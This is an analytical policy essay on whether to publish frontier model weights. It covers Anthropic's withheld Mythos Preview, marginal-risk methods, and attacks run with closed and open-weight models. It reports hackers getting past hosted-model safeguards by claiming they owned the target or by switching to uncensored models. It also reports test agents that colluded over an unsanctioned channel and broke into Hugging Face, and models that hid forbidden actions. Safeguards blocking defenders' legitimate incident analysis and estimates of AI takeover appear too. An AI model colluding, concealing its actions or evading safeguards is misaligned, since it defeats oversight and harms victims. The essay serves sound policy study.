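Some developers abroad do take safety precautions. Z.ai helped write the framework with the three zones, and Moonshot says it removed hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. But these steps are voluntary, and one capable developer that skips them can undo much of the benefit and weaken the case for restraint elsewhere. Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling partly by saying that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas. That is reasonable for one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious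 one sets the standard for all. Concordia AI and Z.ai warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and ask developers to review the trend periodically. MacCarthy and Amodei conclude that a testing regime will eventually need China's participation.

### Changes made after the test

Some critics think safety reviews of open models are pointless because criminals will use an altered copy with the safeguards removed. MacCarthy answers that people can also bypass the safeguards of closed models, by distilling or fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right that closed models are imperfect, but the provider of a closed model can cut off a customer who bypasses its safeguards.

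A better answer is to test altered versions of a model before releasing it, as Thinking Machines did. If the model still can't help much with an attack once its safeguards are removed, removing them matters less. But such a test shows only how much help the testers managed to get from the model, and a year later an attacker may have better fine-tuning methods or agent tooling. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to test again after important changes, including changes to a model's tools, but once the weights are public, a bad result can only serve as a warning. They also note that models increasingly behave differently when someone is testing them.

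A cautious regulator would therefore block some models that pass by a narrow margin. Nobody has settled how wide the margin should be. Thinking Machines acknowledges it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

### Who gains from the rules

Buytaert also worries that rules only the largest companies can satisfy would protect them from competition without making anyone safer. That worry is harder to dismiss because those companies are asking for rules. In September 2026 OpenAI called on Congress to make safety requirements mandatory. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the requirements should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier and should not become "open-weights policy by another name".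 Stanciuc (2026) was sceptical in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarking that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

One safeguard is to keep the companies from writing the rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to have the final say on standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years.

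Exempting less capable models, as Amodei and Lehane both propose, would spare most start-ups and researchers, but not a company that wants to publish a frontier model. That company would face a stricter threshold than a closed rival with an equally capable model, because the rival can monitor its customers. Among frontier models, a capability rule therefore favours closed ones even if officials apply it fairly. People who consider monitoring essential will accept this, but it still harms competition.

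The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting the leading laboratories the antitrust exemption they want in order to work together against theft and distillation. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations.

That bargain only works if some capable models can pass. Özcan and colleagues say some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think withholding such models may still be safest, especially if governments, safety institutes and technical experts in many countries agree on it.

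## The case for never releasing the most capable systems

A developer can control who uses a model only while nobody else has a copy of the weights. Some people who expect future models to be very dangerous therefore conclude that developers should never publish the weights of the most capable ones. Others would go further and keep the public from using such models even through a hosted service, or stop anyone from building them.

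### From GPT-2 to structured access

The best-known early attempt to hold back a language model began in February 2019, when OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. It released the larger versions over the next nine months, ending in November with the full model of 1.5 billion weights. By then, two computer science graduates from Brown University had published a replica of the full model. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download, has roughly 2,000 times as many weights.

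Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, considers OpenAI's staged release a very imprecise way to prevent misuse. OpenAI expected the smaller versions to write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at most other things. In another of his examples, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produced its replies, because the replies were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but people who found a substitute online got the whole thing. He thinks any attempt to publish only part of a technology has this problem, because any amount of information that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones.

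His alternative is structured access, which he compares to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. It combines two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version. An early example was OpenAI's service for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI allowed some uses (such as extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (such as spam), and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could also change these rules later.

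This is an argument against publishing the weights of dangerous models, but not against letting the public use them. Shevlane also wants outside researchers to be able to study private models. For example, a developer could run a researcher's analysis tool on the model and send back the results.

### An estimate of the deaths from open weights

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Its main concern was biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models with that ability would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, though with a lot of uncertainty.

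Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching his total requires either a probability of about 0.3% or some allowance for pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. He does expect a few extreme events to account for much of the risk. One widely reported attack might also inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings in the US.

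The estimate compares open release with a world in which nobody publishes such weights and hosted models have good safeguards. If attackers can easily get the same help from a hosted model, or from weights that another developer has published, a new release causes fewer additional deaths. The estimate also depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to cause a pandemic.

Greenblatt thinks much better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability. Screening would do less once models can help experts design new weapons. Developers could also leave virology data out of training, which he guesses might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, even though an attacker could fine-tune the model on the missing material.

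At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that open weights bring economic benefits that large. He still thinks that releasing models at this level would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce larger risks from AI. He sees a roughly 30% chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans, and he expects takeover and other AI risks to kill about 20% of humanity on average, or around 1.6 billion people. If open weights reduced this expected toll by just one part in 16,000, they would offset a year of pandemic deaths.

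He expects such a reduction because researchers outside the AI companies could study and modify capable models, and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. But the effect might be too small, or might even be the reverse, since open weights also help outsiders make AI more powerful. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could withhold the largest models and keep most of the research benefit. Greenblatt also says the benefit of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access, as Shevlane proposed.

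Greenblatt would probably oppose open weights for models that can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He leans the same way, but is less certain, on models that greatly accelerate bioweapons research. His argument therefore supports withholding weights above a threshold, though a higher one than many campaigners want.

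### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the best-documented case of a developer withholding a model because of its abilities. Early in training, the company saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's computer systems before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had run such a check. Internal use began on 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

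On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Its voluntary safety policy did not require this, and it judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. It withheld the model mainly because of concerns about hacking. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn software flaws into complete attacks. One test used 41 old flaws in V8, which runs web page code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same harness, though one did so twice with a private harness.

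*Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. The eleven launch partners were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to offer models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

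The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

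Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in two of ten attempts and beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months. The gap looked wider in other tests. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on another hacking test and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. OpenAI let the public use GPT-5.5 only with strict guardrails and gave vetted defenders versions with fewer restrictions.

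On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. It said much the same on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), when it added about 150 more organisations to the project, including power, water and healthcare providers, from more than 15 countries. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to the Glasswing partners the same day with the hacking safeguards removed.

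Separate AI systems screen requests to Fable 5. At launch, they sent some requests to a weaker model instead: those about hacking, most of those about biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts at distillation. Anthropic said this rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers, who were offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request). The UK institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months, which is hard to reconcile with its statement a week earlier that it had not yet developed adequate ones.

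A US export directive took both models offline for part of June, and Anthropic later restored them. Anthropic kept all the weights private throughout. The public gained access to a model of this class, with safeguards, 63 days after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview.

### What the delay bought defenders

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. Palo Alto Networks released an update with over five times its usual number of patches. For large software companies, these results support Willison's view that extra time for trusted teams is a reasonable trade-off.

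Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, gained less. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Two days before Fable 5 came out, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them. Extra months did not help much, as by early November Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

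One reason is that people have to check what the model finds. By October they had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The model also overrates the severity of flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

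However, the public record understates the benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. The figures conflict even for open-source software. In September, Garrity found 202 fixes in the record, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

Some of the work did not need a secret model either. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could move faster because they were mostly fixing their own code. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier went further and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The tests above don't settle that point because they are mostly about exploiting flaws, where Mythos had a clear lead.

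Defenders also need time to install patches, because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already public Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to estimate how long a developer should give defenders exclusive access to a model like Mythos Preview. The estimate is about 168 days, which in the paper's model lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. A temporary head start also does better than a permanent embargo. The exact number depends on uncertain assumptions, but some head start was best in at least 80% of the variations tried. Anthropic's partners had less than 168 days, even counting the several weeks that many of them had used the model before April. But the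 public version came with safeguards, so attackers did not get the same tool when the head start ended.

### How much to withhold

The Mythos case involved both a lasting refusal to publish weights and a temporary refusal to give the public access. The table compares these two rules with a ban on building such systems.

| Rule | What it still allows | Main dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No open weights | Anyone may use the model through a hosted service | Customers get past the safeguards; others steal or distil the model |
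| No public access | The developer and chosen partners may use the model | Partners or staff misuse or leak it; the model causes harm by itself |
| No building | Developers may train weaker models | Somebody trains a dangerous model in secret |

Keeping only the weights private preserves most of the public benefit. If Anthropic's figures are right, users had the model's full ability in more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5. A scientist whose questions about viruses go to a weaker model loses something, but a programmer or an accountant loses almost nothing. However, this approach depends entirely on the safeguards, and the hacker in the OALABS case got past those of two hosted models.

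Keeping the public out removes most of the people who might try this and makes distillation harder, but it also withholds the model from everyone who would have used it well. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a few months while a developer improves its safeguards or defenders prepare. To justify withholding the model permanently, a developer would need to believe that no safeguards on a hosted service could ever be good enough.

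### When other developers catch up

One developer's decision to withhold a model does not stop others from releasing a similar one, so it may do little more than delay public access to those capabilities. Outsiders replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, and GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

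Companies can come to restrict their most capable models even without a law. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, yet both reserved their least restricted hacking models for vetted users. Each would suffer if criminals used its model in a major attack. Greenblatt guesses that large companies and governments will mostly stop wanting to publish weights once models are dangerous enough, so he sees little need to campaign against publication. He admits that a company might still publish for commercial reasons, such as to undercut a competitor that charges for a similar model.

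### Who decides on access

Withholding a model gives power to the people who still have it. Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Mythos Preview, and its launch partners included several of the world's largest companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that outside researchers studying AI and software security had to use public models. They could not check Anthropic's claims, and Schneier complained that the company was in effect saying "trust us". According to a report cited by Axios, the White House also tried to influence who got access, urging Anthropic not to add more organisations.

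Shevlane anticipated this criticism and replies that developers need not make the decisions alone, since governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. A central organisation could also host models from many developers and decide who may use each one. He also doubts that open release spreads power evenly, because it lets people use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. For example, staff whose employer monitors them with AI can't ask to use the same system on their boss.

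This reply answers the claim that open release makes society equal better than it answers the worry about secrecy. A developer that keeps its best model entirely to itself can use it to improve its products and train the next model, and competitors or regulators may not know what the model can do. Anthropic published a long account of Mythos Preview's abilities even though it was not selling the model to the public. If other developers withhold models without publishing similar accounts, outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether the secrecy is justified.

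### Harm without a release

Keeping a model private does not prevent harm that the model causes while its developer is using or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. No criminal had obtained the agents, and a ban on open release would not have prevented the break-in.

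Anthropic checked Mythos Preview with this kind of danger in mind before using it internally. The system card describes it as the best aligned model the company had trained, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what Anthropic intended. The card also reports rare cases in which models took clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide having done so. Anthropic considered the overall risk from such behaviour very low, but higher than for its earlier models. A 24-hour review might miss behaviour that appears once in many thousands of tasks.

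Such incidents are not misuse, but they bear on the proposal by some people to withhold a dangerous model from the public while letting its developer keep using it. That restriction isn't enough if much of the danger comes from the model itself.

### Refusing to build

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, thinks the model itself is most of the danger. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like current methods, would pursue goals its makers did not intend and would kill everyone. They think this would happen however careful the developer was, and whether or not anyone had published the weights. They therefore want an international agreement to stop the work that leads to such systems. Barnett's argument about copied files supports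 the same policy for a different reason.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, also wants a treaty. It proposes pausing the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. Training could resume once those conditions were met, so the proposal is not a permanent ban. A company that trained such a system during the pause would violate it even if it never released the system.

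Someone who worries only about misuse has less reason to oppose building the most capable models. A private model with excellent security and a few trusted users would give criminals almost nothing, and it could help defenders, as Mythos Preview helped Mozilla. People who doubt that developers can keep weights secure, or who expect to lose control of the model, have a much stronger case against building it.

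A ban on building the most capable systems would bind all developers, and it would prevent a few companies from gaining power through models that nobody else may use. But someone would have to enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, with international monitoring of anyone who has more. Running Llama 3.1 405B takes about eight such chips, so the monitoring would reach many organisations that run models but don't train them.

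## The case for open release and stronger defences

Many of the organisations that run downloaded models are companies, universities and public bodies doing ordinary work. Supporters of open release think governments should not stop it, because these organisations gain too much from it. They accept that criminals will get capable models too, and they want society to prepare for that.

### What users gain from published weights

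Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted a new industry campaign for open weights when it came close to the best American models in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies issued an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026) and more than 270 by 3 August. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon also signed, but Anthropic did not.

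Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them on. It is harder to explain by self-interest why OpenAI and Google signed, though opposing a ban on open weights doesn't commit either company to publishing its best models.

The signatories make three economic arguments. A start-up or a school can build on a published model without paying to train one. Competition between many developers lowers prices. A customer who holds the weights can adapt the model, keep its own data and avoid depending on one supplier. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

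In June 2026, a US export directive took Claude Fable 5 offline for part of the month, and its users had to wait or switch to another model. Nobody else can switch off a model that a customer has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. A hospital that does this can process patients' records without sending them to another company. It loses this benefit if it uses the same open-weight model through an outside hosting service.

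Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal calculations, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. A company that hosts a model may change or retire it halfway through a study. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that minority-language groups can also fine-tune an open model to work better in their own language. It also warns that flaws people find in open models can expose flaws in closed ones.

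Most of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. The signatories themselves advise organisations to use efficient, specialised models for most work and save the most capable ones for problems that need them. If people use AI this way, a rule that held back only a few models would have little effect on most users. The exceptions are researchers who need to study the most capable models and companies that want to compete with the leading developers.

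### Countries that cannot train their own models

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a bigger problem for countries without the hardware to train a large model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 of the cloud regions with these chips, and all other countries combined had 52. By another estimate, the US has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%.

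A ministry in a country without these chips can send its citizens' data to a foreign provider or run a small downloaded model on ordinary servers. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting open weights would take away the second option. He expects people would then use AI through unofficial channels, rely more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Authorities would see less of what people did with AI, and the risk would move elsewhere but might not shrink.

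His evidence for this is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. People evade restrictions on chips and hosted services, but neither example involved a restriction on weights.

The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Gomes argues that even cheap hosted access leaves a country's data with a foreign company and doesn't give the country the ability to train or adapt models for itself.

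Open weights provide only partial independence. A government that builds on Kimi or Qwen depends on Chinese developers to keep publishing new versions, and it may not have the hardware to run the largest ones. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would be least likely to restrict the small models that the government can run on ordinary servers. The sovereignty argument is therefore much stronger against a general ban than against withholding a few frontier models.

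Gomes doesn't want openness without controls. He would build some of them into new AI chips, starting with three rules:

- The chips would keep signed records of large training runs.
- The most capable models would run only on approved machines, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies.
- The chips would check in periodically with a licensing authority and lose some of their abilities if they failed to do so.

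Existing chips would keep working for years without these features. The rule about approved machines also conflicts with his aim, because a model that users can't freely copy isn't open in the usual sense.

### How to measure marginal risk

A model can be useful to criminals without its release making much difference, if they could get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to estimate the difference, or marginal risk. The method has six steps, illustrated here with phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into giving away passwords:

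1. **Identify the threat.** Specify who would misuse the model and how. For example, a fraudster might use it to write convincing emails to a company's staff.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Find out how much phishing happens without open models. Fraudsters can already write emails themselves or use a closed model.
3. **List the existing defences.** Email providers filter suspicious messages, and browsers block known fraudulent sites.
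4. **Look for evidence of extra harm.** Compare what fraudsters achieve with the open model and without it. Showing that the model can write a phishing email isn't enough.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Better filters might stop the additional emails, or they might not.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** The answer may change if, say, the next model can also hold a conversation with the victim.

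Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found most of them incomplete. They also assessed two harms themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use AI as well. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images made without consent to be considerable, and good defences seemed hard to find.

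The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, used the same idea in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It compared open-weight models with closed ones and with other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it regularly, and be ready to act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to some models.

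### What has changed since 2024

The NTIA published its advice a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), Kimi refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

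Kimi did this even though Moonshot had removed hacking data from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in later training. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the company aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Releasing a model that only equals Mythos 5 arguably meets that aim, but anyone can download Kimi, whereas Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to approved users.

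The marginal risk of releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore depends on what each attacker could use instead. The release adds little for someone who already has Mythos 5. It may add a great deal for a criminal who would otherwise have to use Claude Fable 5, which sends hacking requests to a weaker model, and rather less for one who can get past such safeguards. Estimates of how much misuse a release will cause should compare the model with what likely attackers could otherwise get, because comparing it with the best model in existence hides most of the risk.

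The evidence on biology has also changed. Anthropic's 2025 concern about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons may also apply to newer open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor who uses them.

The NTIA's case for waiting also depended on the government continuing to monitor open-weight models. The voluntary US review set up in 2026 appears to leave them out. If so, the government has followed the NTIA's advice not to restrict these models but missed an obvious way to follow its advice on monitoring.

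### Attacks with closed models

Publishing weights adds less risk if criminals can do the same damage with closed models. The best-known evidence that they can is the OALABS case, in which one hacker used Claude and GPT models to break into at least 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he copied a software developer's Claude agent onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered him, downloaded his whole working folder and gave it to OALABS. The folder contained several other stolen Claude installations.

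His instructions were often as vague as "recon this", meaning the agent should look for ways in. The agent found exposed services, identified flaws, wrote code to exploit them and collected data and passwords. It then wrote a report estimating what the stolen data was worth. Most of the refusals came at this point, because someone who has permission to test a company's security has no reason to sell its data. He eventually got a list of suggestions, including extortion and selling access.

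The case shows that a person with little skill can do serious damage with hosted models despite their safeguards, but not that the safeguards are useless. Investigators learned about this hacker because he was careless, and his case doesn't indicate how many other people gave up after a refusal. There is no confirmation in the logs that he made any money. He also didn't try the same attacks with an open-weight model, so the case isn't evidence that either kind of model is more dangerous than the other.

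OALABS opposes making models refuse more requests. Thousands of security professionals describe their work in the same words the hacker used, so broader refusals would hinder them, while criminals could switch to older or less restricted models. This is a fair objection to refusals based only on what a user claims. Providers could instead check the identity of people who ask for help with hacking, although that would not have stopped a thief using somebody else's account.

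Other investigations have found frequent misuse of closed models. Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed. Safeguards did little to stop the hackers, many of whom got past them just by claiming that they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking competition. In September, Anthropic (2026) described attacks on multiple victims by a political activist with stolen access keys, several people seeking money, and a state spy. Google Cloud found that Xanthorox, which its sellers marketed to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial services with their safeguards bypassed.

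The hackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). That may exaggerate the share of closed models in crime as a whole, because Talos studied the records that cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Codex leave on a user's computer, and someone running a downloaded model may not leave the same records. In one case, a hacker whose model refused a request switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

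Talos also found that skill still matters. Experienced hackers used AI to find previously unknown flaws, while novices built tools that worked poorly and couldn't improve them. But less skilled hackers still did harm. A French-speaking hacker whom Talos considered a novice-to-intermediate programmer scanned 9,180 systems and took passwords and source code from 54.

### Attacks with open-weight models

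Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the clearest public account from 2026 of an attack with an open-weight model. In May, a Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek to choose targets and attack them without further instructions. When its first attempts failed, DeepSeek compared ten families of software and picked a more promising one. It found 25,209 exposed systems in China, sampled about 100, identified three with a known flaw and tried to break in. The targets' settings blocked all of these automated attacks. The hacker did more damage manually, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

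The hacker reached DeepSeek through the company's hosted service, so keeping the weights private would not have prevented the attack. DeepSeek could have closed the account. OpenAI disabled an account it believed belonged to the same campaign, after its models had refused some requests. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it had few controls. This suggests that good safeguards on a hosted service push some attackers away, even though the OALABS hacker got past them.

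The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported a larger effect. It found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, and the groups might also have increased their attacks for other reasons. CybersecAsia adds that the groups found the safeguards on Western models harder to bypass and Kimi K3 too expensive for wide use. Cost may be less of a barrier to attacking selected targets if a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro really costs about $42.

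None of these accounts describes a serious attack that clearly depended on downloaded weights. This is weak evidence that open release is safe, since no provider sees the requests people send to models on their own computers. Still, it means much of the present harm comes through services whose operators could do more to stop it.

### How society could adapt

Those who expect capable models to spread want society to stop more of the harm at later stages. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread to a given extent. They distinguish measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. Applied to hacking and pandemics, the scheme looks like this:

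| Aim | Hacking | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Arrest hackers and shut down their servers | Refuse suspicious orders for DNA |
| Defend against it | Fix software flaws and limit what an intruder can reach | Keep protective equipment ready and clean indoor air |
| Remedy its effects | Restore systems from backups | Detect outbreaks early and produce vaccines |

To patch a flaw, someone has to find it, then write, test and release a fix, and every user has to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but the other steps have not kept up. Volunteers had fixed only a small share of the flaws reported to them through Project Glasswing. Many devices also go without updates for years. One hacker in the Talos study, with little understanding of programming, seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted to use them to overload websites. Governments could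 require manufacturers to provide automatic updates for a minimum number of years, and could pay maintainers of widely used free software to review and fix flaws.

**DNA synthesis screening.** Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, check who the customer is, and have an expert examine suspicious cases. A careless supplier can undermine the others' screening. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA.

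AI can also make screening harder. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that screening software missed many toxins and other dangerous proteins that the researchers had redesigned with AI on a computer. The researchers helped the software's makers update it before publishing, which is how adaptation is meant to work, though the updated tools still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to function. They also limited the most sensitive data to approved users, so even this good example of adaptation included some restriction.

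To detect outbreaks, health agencies test sewage and swabs from travellers for known diseases, but an engineered virus might not be on their list. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can reveal an unfamiliar virus if enough of it is present. Scientists can then look for sequences that are spreading quickly or seem to have been altered. Earlier warning gives health services more time to isolate patients and begin work on a vaccine, though some people will already have caught the disease.

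Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if no developer published another model, because they also work against natural diseases and human hackers, but someone has to pay for them. The signatories of the industry letter ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, to share data and tools for training and testing, and to avoid premature restrictions. They don't ask it to fund patching, DNA screening or outbreak detection. Publishing models without funding these defences omits the part of the policy that is supposed to make open release safe.

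### Whether openness helps defenders against hacking

The signatories also argue that open models help defenders directly, because more people can look for flaws and practise responding to attacks. Moonshot makes a similar argument about older systems that get little attention from security experts.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides some support for this case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so none of the stolen passwords in the records had to go to an outside company. According to Lawfare, GLM-5.2 helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. SC Media reported that Hugging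 Face now advises others to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

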